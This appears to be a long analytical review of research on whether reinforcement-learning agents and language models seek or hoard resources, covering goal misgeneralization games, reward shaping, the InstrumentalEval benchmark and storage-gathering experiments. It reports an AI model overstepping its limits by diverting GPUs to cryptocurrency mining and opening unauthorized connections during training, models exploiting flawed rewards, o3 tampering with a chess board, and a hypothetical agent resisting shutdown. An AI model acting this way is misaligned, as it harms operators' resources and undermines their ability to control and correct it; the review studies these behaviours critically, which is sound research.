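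Later work has looked at agents that share a goal. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis argue that training a team only on its task can concentrate power, so that one agent's failure or bad intent could ruin the result for all of them. In their account, this can happen without any agent competing for power, as a side effect of dividing labour efficiently. They propose adding a term to the training objective to spread power more evenly.

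### Putting a price on computation

None of the agents so far was penalized directly for the resources it used. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) penalized an agent for using computation. An ordinary DQN agent for Atari games processes the screen and picks an action 12 times a second, whether or not anything important is happening. The researchers let their agent choose how long to repeat each action before looking again, so it could make as few as 1.5 decisions a second. Each decision reduced its reward by a fixed amount.

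They set this penalty for each game by dividing a trained DQN agent's total reward by the number of decisions it had made. If the DQN agent earned 6 points with 120 decisions, the penalty would be 0.05 points per decision, which would cancel everything it had earned. An agent that earned the same 6 points with 36 decisions would lose 1.8 and keep 4.2.

Across 46 games, agents penalized for computation averaged 3.6 decisions a second, less than a third of the usual 12. They scored higher than agents without the penalty in 75% of the games. The largest gain was 487%, in Amidar, and the largest loss was 30%, in Demon Attack. Both kinds of agent made 40 million decisions in training, so the ones that decided less often saw more of each game. The researchers found no link between larger reductions in decisions and larger gains in score, and mention better credit assignment and exploration as possible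 explanations for the gains.

The savings came mainly when decisions mattered less. In Pong, the agent decided more often as the ball approached its paddle and less often after hitting it. In Breakout, the agent halved its rate of decisions early in training, when it could hardly score, and raised the rate again as it improved.

In three games, the researchers also varied the penalty for each decision from one-tenth to ten times its usual level. Agents made fewer decisions when the penalty was higher and came closer to 12 decisions a second when it was lower. In Pong they could make far fewer decisions and still play well, but in Breakout and Asterix a high penalty lowered their scores. One would expect this pattern from agents that use a resource because it helps them earn reward.

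The ordinary agent couldn't choose to use less computation, because its designers had fixed the rate, so the result doesn't show that agents waste two-thirds of their computation when it is free. Computation in these games also can't be saved up, so the study is about how much agents use rather than accumulate.

An agent has no reason to economize on a resource that its reward ignores. As Orenstein and colleagues point out, unless computation is penalized, the agent's value estimates don't distinguish between options that use very different amounts of it. How much the agent uses then depends on what helps its score, what it happened to learn and what its designers set as the default. Heavy use of a free resource, or a large stock of free wood in Crafter, would therefore be weak evidence that the agent wants that resource.

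The result is encouraging for designers who can measure a resource and attach a penalty to it. It helps less with resources they haven't thought of, such as an agent's access to other computers, because they have to identify a resource before they can penalize it.

### Varying the reward and the training method together

The claim that agents gather resources whatever the reward and however they are trained has two parts that can vary. None of these studies varies both widely in the same world:

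| Study | Rewards | How agents found their policies |
|---|---|---|
| Harris and Suo | Many random ones | Exact calculation |
| *Scaling Empowered Agents* in Crafter | Inventory empowerment, or survival | Variants of one empowerment method, or training for survival |
| Perolat and colleagues | Apples | DQN |
| Baker and colleagues | Hiding, and its opposite | PPO |
| Orenstein and colleagues | Game scores, with several prices for computation | DQN, with some tests of the related algorithm Rainbow |

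Only one of these experiments uses many rewards, and it involves no training. Orenstein and colleagues come closest to varying both the training algorithm and the reward, but they use two forms of Q-learning and change only the price of computation within each game.

The basic test from the last section would vary both the reward function and the training method, and it could be run with little compute. The two-agent maze has only 961 states, and an environment with a single agent and a small store of materials would have about as many. With 100 reward functions, four training methods and 20 random seeds for each combination, the test would take 8,000 short training runs.

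## Do agents keep gathering when resources are no longer useful?

The experiments in the last section mostly tested agents in the environments where they had trained, and none clearly showed an agent hoarding. Hoarding is easier to see when researchers change the environment after training so that a resource the agent always needed becomes plentiful or useless. If the agent keeps collecting it, the resource may have become a goal in itself rather than a means to one.

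### Keys and chests

The best-known example is a maze game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, but it earns reward only for opening chests.

In training, each maze had twice as many chests as keys. With three keys and six chests, for example, the agent can open at most three chests, so every key is worth collecting. An agent that collects only the keys it needs and one that collects every key it sees will both pick up three keys and open three chests. Training teaches the agent to visit chests, because an agent that ignored them would earn nothing, but it never includes a key that the agent should leave behind.

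For the test, the researchers reversed the ratio, so there were twice as many keys as chests and half of the keys were useless. The agents typically went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This delays the reward, and with the discount factor used in training, 0.999, an extra 100 steps before opening a chest reduces its value by about 10%. Occasionally an agent lost more than that because it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys that the game displays in a corner of the screen, leaving chests unopened.

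Collecting the surplus keys was hoarding, because the detours lowered the agents' return. It was also goal misgeneralization rather than a general loss of skill, since the agents still found their way through unfamiliar mazes.

The experiment doesn't measure how severe the hoarding was. Langosco and colleagues report the ratios but not how many surplus keys the agents collected. Their graph shows a much lower average return in the test than in training, but the number of chests an agent could open may also have differed.

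The agents also may not have had a single goal of collecting keys. The researchers examined agents trained on CoinRun, the game in which agents ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. One part of each agent estimates how good a situation is, and another chooses actions. The estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. If the two parts of one agent can learn different goals, "the agent values keys" may be too simple a description.

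Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn such goals partly because those goals are easier to learn. Keys come before chests and turn up more often, so they give the agent more frequent signs of progress.

### Shields without monsters

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provides a clearer comparison. Its agent moves around a grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield earns no points. The best policy is therefore to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

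The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200, then tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the first group had rarely seen a world without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

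The agents trained on short episodes ate some apples, so they hadn't learned to value only shields. Their behaviour fell between the best policy and collecting shields regardless of monsters. As the section on training methods explained, short episodes can prevent an agent from learning to gather. In this case, the agents did gather, but the short episodes kept them from learning when to stop.

### Cutting down the last tree

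Shah and colleagues also trained an agent to chop trees, with one point for each. The grid holds up to ten trees, and new ones appear more often when more are standing. With their settings, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees, 22% with five and 9% with one, but only one in a million with none.

At first the agent chopped rarely and the grid stayed full. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment, and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop only when there were seven or more trees. When the chance of regrowth on a treeless grid was zero, the forest never recovered.

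The tree-chopping agent isn't evidence of hoarding, though people often cite it alongside the agent that collected keys. It was rewarded directly for chopping, so chopping was never just a means. Standing trees were the resource that helped it later, and it kept too few of them. Earlier in training, the agent wasn't skilled enough to run out of trees, so chopping faster had always earned it more reward.

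The tree agent eventually corrected its mistake because it was still learning. The agents in the key and shield tests were no longer learning, so those tests can't show how long they would have kept hoarding if they had continued to lose reward for it.

All these agents are small neural networks in simple games. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

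### Teaching an agent when to stop

The obvious remedy is to include some situations in training where the resource is plentiful. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The game with keys and chests seems to require a larger share. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built a new version in which most training levels had three keys and ten chests, and a small share had ten keys and three chests. With ordinary training, agents collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the levels had surplus keys.

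Ordinary training has trouble with rare levels because it maximizes average return. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels have surplus keys. An agent that earns nothing on those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, the agent may well still fail on those levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. If the agent wastes time on surplus keys, levels that have them produce high regret, so the training program selects them more often. They proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum must perform nearly as well as possible under any mix of the available levels. In experiments, the most flexible version of the method worked even when only one level in 100,000 had surplus keys, provided the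 program could calculate the best possible return exactly.

Usually a program has to estimate that figure. The estimate used here was the highest return the agent had achieved on the level so far. Suppose an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one. When the agent opens one again, the program estimates a regret of zero, which gives no grounds for selecting that level. With this estimate, the most flexible method did worse than ordinary training in the key game, although regret-based methods usually helped in the other two games.

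Further training may not fully erase an old goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), agents learned to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze, and many then trained on a second object. After the second stage, these agents were still drawn to features of the first object, even if the second object didn't share them. The objects weren't resources, but the result suggests that an agent trained to collect keys might still favour them after training on a task without keys.

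### Why reward the means at all?

In the cases so far, the reward functions were correct but the agents learned the wrong thing from them. Designers also sometimes deliberately reward a means to the goal, such as gathering resources, because agents with limited experience or computing power may otherwise never reach the goal.

The gathering task from the section on training methods shows why. The agent can cash in immediately for 1 point, or gather first and then cash in for 3. An agent that looks only one step ahead will cash in immediately. If the designer adds a bonus of 1.5 points for gathering, the same agent gathers before cashing in, because 1.5 is more than 1. Its return under the original reward, with γ = 0.9, rises from 1 to 2.7.

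Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg searched for the reward functions that lead a limited learner to do best by some other measure, such as evolutionary fitness. Langosco and colleagues summarize the work as showing that such learners often earn more of the true reward when they train on a substitute. The best substitute often rewards means as well as ends. Evolutionary biologists give a similar explanation for why animals want food and play, which contribute only indirectly to their number of descendants.

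But a bonus that helps a limited agent can hurt a more capable one. Suppose the agent in the gathering task can collect the bonus every time it gathers, but its stock is worth 3 however much it gathers. The short-sighted agent gathers once and cashes in, because 3 is more than 1.5. An agent that plans ahead with γ = 0.9 can earn 15 by gathering forever, or 4.2 by gathering once and cashing in, so it never cashes in and earns none of the original reward.

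Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to avoid this problem in 1999. The designer gives each state a score and adds to the reward γ times the new state's score, minus the old state's score. If having a stock scores 1.5 and everything else scores 0, the first gathering earns 1.35, gathering again loses 0.15, and cashing in earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The short-sighted agent still gathers once and cashes in. The far-sighted agent now gets 2.7 for doing the same and 0 for gathering forever, the same totals as without the bonus.

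Designers still use simpler bonuses. In a game where the agent needs a key to get through a locked door, *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) gives 0.2 points for the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. A bonus like this is safe if the agent can earn it only once. If the agent could drop the key and pick it up again for another 0.2, six pickups would earn more than reaching the goal.

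### A slight mixture of means and ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives an example where even a small bonus for the means to a goal turns the best policy into the worst.

The agent moves between three states: a common state that gives no reward, an instrumental state that gives a reward of −1, and a goal state that gives a large reward, M. At each step it can try to move or stay. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability, ε. From the instrumental state, moving always leads to the goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state. The task never ends, and the agent maximizes its average reward per step.

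If M = 1,000 and ε = 1/100, a full round lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 999 points. That is about 9.8 points per step, the most any policy can earn. Staying in the instrumental state forever earns the least, −1 point per step.

The instrumental state nevertheless has a high value, meaning that an agent there has good prospects. Compared with an agent in the common state, it has saved an average of 100 steps, worth about 9.8 points each. Now suppose the designer's reward function accidentally mixes 98% of the true reward with 2% of this value:

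| State | True reward | Value, compared with the common state | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 979 | 18.6 |
| Goal | 1,000 | 990 | 999.8 |

Under the mixed reward, looping earns about 10 points per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 18.6. The best policy is therefore to stay there and never reach the goal again. With these numbers, this happens once value makes up just over 1.1% of the mixture.

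Such a mixture can arise when a program learns a reward function from people's choices. People often compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and standard methods assume that people consider only the rewards within each clip. But someone might prefer a clip that ends with the agent holding a key because the agent is then closer to a chest. The paper proves that if people judge this way, and each comparison covers two possible moves from the same state, the learned reward function equals the value, apart from a constant. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

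An environment is sensitive to this mistake when the agent can't return often to states with high reward and can spend a lot of time in a state with good prospects but a reward well below average. In the key game, the number of keys limits the damage, because an agent can earn a bonus for each key only once. A mine that never ran out would be riskier, especially if the chest it helped to open could be opened only once. The agent stuck at the top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge, described earlier, fits this pattern.

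The paper also describes a hypothetical agent that people want to shut down. If the learned reward function rewards it for steps toward shutting down, the agent may stay on so that it can keep taking those steps. This differs from Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments, in which staying on is useful for some further goal.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper leaves a more general result for future work. The agent in the example follows the best policy for the reward function it was given, so, like Bostrom's paperclip agent, it isn't hoarding. Adding levels with surplus keys wouldn't fix this kind of error, because the reward function would be wrong in those levels too.

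### Would a broadly trained model make the same mistake?

Thorstad accepts that a simple agent can come to pursue keys for their own sake, but he expects broader training to make such errors rarer. He points out that any current language model can explain why it would be wrong to collect keys and ignore chests. When he suggested this strategy to GPT-4o, the model rejected it as "inefficient and suboptimal".

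The experiments partly support him. With longer episodes, agents stopped collecting shields that were no longer useful, and a modest share of unusual levels helped in CoinRun and the key game. But the results depended on whether training included situations that separated the means from the end. Langosco and colleagues by default trained each agent on 100,000 different levels, and that variety didn't help when chests outnumbered keys in every maze. A language model's training is far broader, but developers can later train it on a narrow set of tasks, all of which may reward gathering the same resource.

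Thorstad's question to GPT-4o also tests something different from the maze experiment. GPT-4o had the information that only chests scored points and had to judge a plan in words, whereas the maze agent had to act after millions of steps in which collecting every key had been useful. Having the right information doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following the partner, even though it could observe the penalties it received.

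Shah and colleagues also found a related mistake in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables before calculating an answer. The instructions said to give the answer once all the values were known, but when the sum had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher often asked a needless question like "What's 6?" first. It was gathering information it already had, even though it had been trained on a vast range of text. But Gopher is an old model, and it learned this pattern from examples in the prompt, not from rewards.

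*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in a grid with keys and doors. The agent always reached its goal when it needed a key to open a door. When the door was removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. In another grid with two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no preference between the paths.

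This suggests that an agent can understand a task and still be drawn to a useless resource, but the effect is modest. The agent picks up a key automatically when it enters the key's square, so some of the 17% may be accidental. Taking the path with the key also required no extra steps. The bias may come from text about games, where picking up keys is usually a good idea, rather than from any reward for collecting them.

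To test Thorstad's claim directly, researchers could train a language model by reinforcement learning on tasks where some resource is always scarce, then make that resource plentiful and add a small penalty for each extra unit. They would ask the model how much it needs and, separately, count how much it takes. If it gives the right number but takes more, it is hoarding despite understanding how much it needs.

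## Does reinforcement learning make language models seek resources?

The agents in the last two sections knew nothing about keys, apples or shields until they started to play. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which it learns to predict a vast amount of text, including advice on saving money, manuals for renting servers and novels about ambitious machines. Summerfield and colleagues note that this text also contains people's schemes for gaining resources and power, and they think it reasonable to assume that models can copy and adapt them. Developers may also teach planning before reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open family of language models, describes training them early on with worked examples of skills such as goal management and backward chaining, which means reasoning from a goal back to the steps it requires.

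This head start can shorten training. In the gathering task from the section on training methods, an agent that almost never gathered at first needed hundreds of updates to learn to do it regularly. A language model that already gathers in half of its attempts can skip that stage, because training only has to strengthen a strategy the model already uses. But a model that takes resources after reinforcement learning might have done the same before it, so researchers have to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning to find out what the rewards contributed.

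The LessWrong essay *power seeking agents will likely be developed* argues that instrumental convergence doesn't apply to pretraining, because the model only learns to continue text in line with its training data. But it predicts that reinforcement learning on long tasks will produce models that choose actions for their consequences, and that these models would have a reason to seek power. Experiments so far have tested only parts of this prediction.

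### From asking models to scoring them

The simplest test is to ask a model whether it wants wealth or power. In 2022, Perez and colleagues asked models about themselves, including how developers had built and trained them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* calls the results inconclusive. It also cites Perez and colleagues' finding that large models trained on human feedback tend to match their answers to the user's views. A model's stated wish for money is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may have picked it up from the question.

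Later researchers gave models a situation and a job to do in it. InstrumentalEval, the 76-task benchmark mentioned earlier, comes from a 2025 paper by Yufei He and colleagues, who asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Alparslan and colleagues describe its six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of the model, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception.

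None of the benchmark's six parts measures whether a model gathers money, computing power or other resources. Hacking and self-copying come closest, since either could give a model control of more machines. But a model could also score high by lying to its boss, so a high score doesn't show how much a model takes when it can take more.

One prompt in the benchmark puts the model in charge of a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. The model must describe its planned actions, including any steps that people might not immediately notice. A model that lists such steps may be scored as deceptive just for answering the question. Summerfield and colleagues make this objection to many studies of scheming. They think researchers often can't tell whether a model has a hidden goal or is just following the prompt.

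One proposed control keeps the structure of a test but changes its story. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. It may waver between the two, much as models in some experiments waver between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down, but people wouldn't consider the dessert version a danger to humanity. A similar control for the conference prompt could ask the model how to plan a surprise party without being noticed. If the model answers both prompts equally readily, its answer about the conference is little evidence of its goals.

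### One model at sixteen points in its training

Alparslan and colleagues ran the benchmark on one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. The first copy had just finished supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The second had also been through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The other 14 came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and those scoring at least 0.5 counted as showing instrumental reasoning.

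| Checkpoint | Positive answers out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 175 | 26 | 34.2% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 600 | 24 | 31.6% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Of the six checkpoints left out of the table, five lie between 35% and 41% and the sixth, at step 1,050, is at 18.4%.

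The rate rose from 25.0% to a peak of 46.1% and then fell to 11.8%, but there is little evidence here that early reinforcement learning raised it at all. Ten of the 16 extra positive answers at the peak had already appeared after DPO, before the first verifiable reward. The peak, at step 200, is also isolated, with nine more positive answers than the checkpoint before it and six more than the one after. With so few tasks, the plausible range at the peak is 34% to 58%, which overlaps heavily with the range after DPO.

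The later fall is clearer. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 tasks changed from positive to negative and three changed the other way. If each of those 16 tasks had been equally likely to change in either direction, a fall at least this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. The paper reports inconsistent p-values for its own two main tests, 0.015 and 0.03 in the abstract and 0.009 and 0.02 in the body, but all four are below the usual threshold of 0.05. These tests account for variation between tasks but not between training runs, and the researchers followed only one run.

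The share of positive answers fell by more than half, but the average score fell by only about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224.

The results also depend on the judge. The researchers had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers. The two judges agreed least at step 200, on 55% of answers, and most on the final model, on 88%. Step 200 also produced the study's highest rate of positive answers, 46%. Two judges who each marked answers positive at random at that rate would agree about 50% of the time, so the actual judges barely did better than chance. Chance agreement is higher when positive answers are rare, because both judges mark most answers negative. At the final model's rate of 11.8%, it would be about 79%, which makes the 88% agreement less impressive.

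The researchers checked whether the framing of the prompts could explain the pattern. Some prompts describe the bad behaviour in openly harmful language, while others mention a good cause. These differences explained about 15% of the variation in scores, but they can't easily explain the trend, because every checkpoint received the same prompts.

### Replies cut short

The limit on reply length raises a more serious doubt. The researchers stopped each reply after 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is tight for a model that reasons at length before answering and whose makers had extended it to handle 65,536 tokens. Alparslan and colleagues list many limitations of their study but don't discuss this one.

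The cap could distort the results in either direction. If the model learned to reason for longer as training went on, more of its later replies would have been cut off before they proposed a plan for the judge to mark. The rate would then fall even if the model's plans were unchanged. A model might also consider deceiving its boss for 900 tokens and reject the idea at token 1,100, after the cutoff. The judge would then see the deception being considered but not rejected, which could raise the rate. Counting how many replies reached the cap at each checkpoint and rerunning the test with a higher cap would settle the matter with little effort.

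The researchers also tested a larger model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, at two points. Its rate fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of reinforcement learning, and was higher than the small model's at both points. Seventeen tasks changed from positive to negative and seven from negative to positive, a somewhat weaker result than for the small model. Nobody tested the checkpoints in between, so it is not known whether the larger model's rate rose early in reinforcement learning.

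Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the fall may result from the kind of reward. When a program checks maths answers and rewards correct ones, a model has little direct incentive to acquire resources, protect itself or deceive anyone. Training may have focused the model on the sort of reasoning that earns that reward. Similarly, an agent in the crafting game that is rewarded only for resting has no reason to learn to chop. If this explanation is right, the study is good evidence against the strongest claim, that reinforcement learning makes models more power-seeking whatever the reward, but it doesn't test whether models learn to gather resources when gathering helps them earn reward.

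### A short addition to the prompt

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used the same benchmark to measure how much a prompt's wording affects a model's answers. He added one of two short endings to every task. The first encouraged the model to put its objective first, avoid interruptions and keep control of the resources it needed to finish. The second required the model to be open and obey human overrides, and forbade it to deceive, copy itself or resist shutdown. Another model judged the answers.

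He tested small and large versions of Qwen3, a family of open models. "Base" models have only been pretrained, "Instruct" models are trained to follow instructions, and "Thinking" models are trained to reason at length.

| Model | Positive answers with the encouraging ending | With the forbidding ending |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
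| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

A few lines of text in the prompt changed the large Instruct model's score by 79 percentage points, while OLMo's highest and lowest scores during training differed by 34. The two studies used different models and judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a score on this benchmark depends at least as much on the instructions in the prompt as on how the model was trained.

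The high figures mostly show that models follow instructions, since the encouraging ending recommends much of what the judge counts. Base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, responded less to both endings. Hoscilowicz reports no results for the tasks without an added ending, so the table doesn't show how the models behave by default.

The table also does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The small Thinking model scored higher than the small Instruct model with both endings, but the large Thinking model scored lower than the large Instruct model with one ending and slightly higher with the other. Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few points.

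### What rewards can teach a language model

There is better evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a language model a useful strategy that nobody requested. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with a built-in flaw, such as a score that only roughly tracks the real goal or a chance for the model to grade itself. Models trained on these games often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Exploiting a loophole is different from acquiring a resource, but training strengthens whatever behavior led to reward, so it could also have strengthened taking extra money or computing power if that had led to more reward.

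It is less clear whether a model would carry such a lesson over to new tasks. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) studied reusable tools, a resource that language models build for themselves. If writing a script takes five units of effort and each use saves two, the model must use the script at least three times to save effort overall. A good policy is therefore to write only the few scripts that the model will use many times.

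Wang and Xu gave models a fixed budget and presented the same kind of problem both as an abstract choice described in words and as a job that involved writing scripts. All four commercial models they tested chose almost perfectly in the abstract form and badly when they had to write scripts. Three of them, Claude Haiku, Claude Opus and GPT-5.4-mini, chose badly even when nobody evaluated the scripts. The fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol, remained selective in that easier version and chose badly only when the scripts had to work.

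They then trained an open Qwen model on the abstract form. It learned to invest well, and still did when they changed the wording, but it got no better at deciding which scripts to write. Because what it learned about investing didn't transfer from a description of tools to actual tools, it doesn't seem to have learned a general tendency to seek resources. But the training was narrow, and the earlier sections showed that training on many tasks can strengthen any first step those tasks share.

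The same gap between words and actions is a reason for caution about InstrumentalEval, which scores only written answers.

### Mining cryptocurrency during training

At least one language model took resources during training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, describes how the team built ROME, a model that completes programming tasks by running commands. ROME trained in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other machines.

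A firewall run by Alibaba Cloud flagged security violations from the team's training servers. Some looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses heavy computation to earn digital coins. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring, and when the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the violations matched episodes in which the model was running code. The team found from the logs that the model had started the actions itself. It had diverted graphics processors to mining and, in another instance, opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine. No task had called for either action, and the team judged that neither was needed to complete one.

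This is stronger evidence than any answer to a questionnaire, because the model used real processors. It also meets one of Summerfield and colleagues' demands, since nobody had set up a scenario to draw the behaviour out. It doesn't meet their demand for a rate. The team writes that it analysed its logs statistically, but its account of the incident doesn't give the number of episodes with or without mining.

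The team's account doesn't show that mining raised the model's reward. Mining would have done so if, for example, the model had spent the coins on computing time that helped it finish its tasks, but the team mentions no such spending. The team also doesn't compare the rewards of episodes with and without mining. If mining had reliably brought more reward, reinforcement learning should have made it more common as training went on, but the team saw no clear pattern over time. This is weak evidence that mining didn't reliably raise reward, since a firewall may miss some cases and the team may have blocked others.

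Mining could also have persisted by chance. If the model earned the same reward with or without it, training would not, on average, have strengthened or weakened the habit, as in the gathering task when the stock was worthless and rewards weren't discounted.

The team describes the incidents as "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. An instrumental action helps an agent towards its goal, but a side effect need not, and the team's observations support only "side effect". They also show that the mining happened during reinforcement learning, but not that reinforcement learning caused it. The model had already learned from a huge quantity of programming text and from recorded work on programming tasks. The team could have separated these causes by giving the same tasks and tools to a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. If that copy had mined too,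 the habit would probably have come from the text.

Under this report's definition, the mining was hoarding only if it lowered the model's return. It certainly cost the team money and used their computing power, but the reward function may have ignored both. An experiment could resolve this by placing a simulated mining program in the sandbox and varying what the coins can buy. A model that mines to increase its return should mine mainly when the coins buy something its task needs.

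The team responded by writing training tasks with hidden security pitfalls, together with example solutions that avoid them. Training on these might well reduce the behaviour, but it wouldn't show where the behaviour came from.

### Selecting directly for storage space

In another experiment, the whole task was to gather a resource. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, placed language models in simulated networks of computers, where they wrote and ran code to free up storage space. If a run ended with more available space than it began with, the researchers saved everything the model had written. After collecting about 4,500 of these records, they trained the model to imitate them, then repeated the process with the improved model.

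Dodgson and colleagues say their system learns without any reward or objective function, because the environment alone determines which behaviour survives. This matters little for the question of instrumental convergence, because keeping only the runs that gained space has much the same effect as giving one point for any gain and none otherwise. The instructions also gave the model the overall goal of discovering and freeing up space for future backups. Storage was therefore a terminal goal, like apples in the apple-picking game, and a model that gathered more of it was learning its assigned task. The researchers trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, which they found more stable than the reinforcement learning algorithms they tried.

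"Survival" is also too strong a word for the process. After 12 rounds of training, one model was freeing little more space than when it began, but the researchers still trained and tested it like the others.

The experiment does show how quickly a language model can improve at taking resources when training selects for it. The researchers trained three copies of the same model, named Terese, Miri and Katalin. For four rounds, each copy trained on all the records it had produced so far. After that, Terese continued this way, while Miri trained only on its three latest sets of records and Katalin on the three sets from its most successful earlier versions.

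| Average space taken per run, in gigabytes | At the start | After 4 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | 5.2 | 19.9 | 25.6 |
| Miri | 5.7 | 10.3 | 14.9 |
| Katalin | 7.3 | 14.7 | 9.5 |

Dodgson and colleagues attribute Katalin's decline to its training records, which mixed successful strategies that didn't fit together. They may be right, but the middle column shows that chance also had a large effect. The three copies had all trained by the same method for four rounds, and Terese was already taking almost twice as much space as Miri. With only one copy for each method, we can't tell how much of the final difference comes from the method.

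### Code that fails at the first attempt

The most interesting observation in the storage experiment concerns extra attempts at running code, a resource that nobody selected for. When a model's code failed, the system returned the error message and allowed further attempts, up to a limit of three. During training, the share of Terese's code that eventually ran successfully rose from 21% to 85%. But the share that worked on the first attempt rose to 55%, then fell to zero and stayed there, and Katalin's first-attempt share also fell to zero.

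Dodgson and colleagues conclude that the models deliberately wrote code that failed, to gain extra turns in which to explore. If so, this would be a real case of instrumental gathering, because extra turns are a resource and the training selected only for storage space. The models hadn't forgotten how to program. On a standard set of programming problems, the last versions of all three still solved 74% to 76% at the first attempt, compared with 78% for the original model.

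Summerfield and colleagues warn about words like "deliberately". In a study they discuss, language models played chess against a much stronger program. One model, o3, tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, which is hard to explain as a slip. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. Unexpected moves, like code that fails, may just be mistakes.

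The training procedure suggests a simpler explanation. The researchers gave every step of a successful run the same credit, including first attempts that had failed, so the models learned to imitate those failures along with the corrections that followed. A small formatting error that always made the first attempt fail, and that the model always corrected on the second, could have become more common in this way and produced the same figures.

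Failures may also have spread because they were useful, without any intention behind them. Runs with more error messages may have given a model more information about the network, so it freed more space and its records were more likely to be kept. Training would then have taught the models to gather turns just as it teaches a Q-learning agent to gather wood.

The researchers could test these explanations by retraining the model in two modified versions of the system. The first would still allow another try after a failed attempt but would return no error message, so the model would learn nothing about the network from failing. The second would leave failed attempts out of the training records. If the habit comes from the value of the information, retraining in the first version should remove it. If it comes from imitation, it should disappear in the second version and persist in the first.
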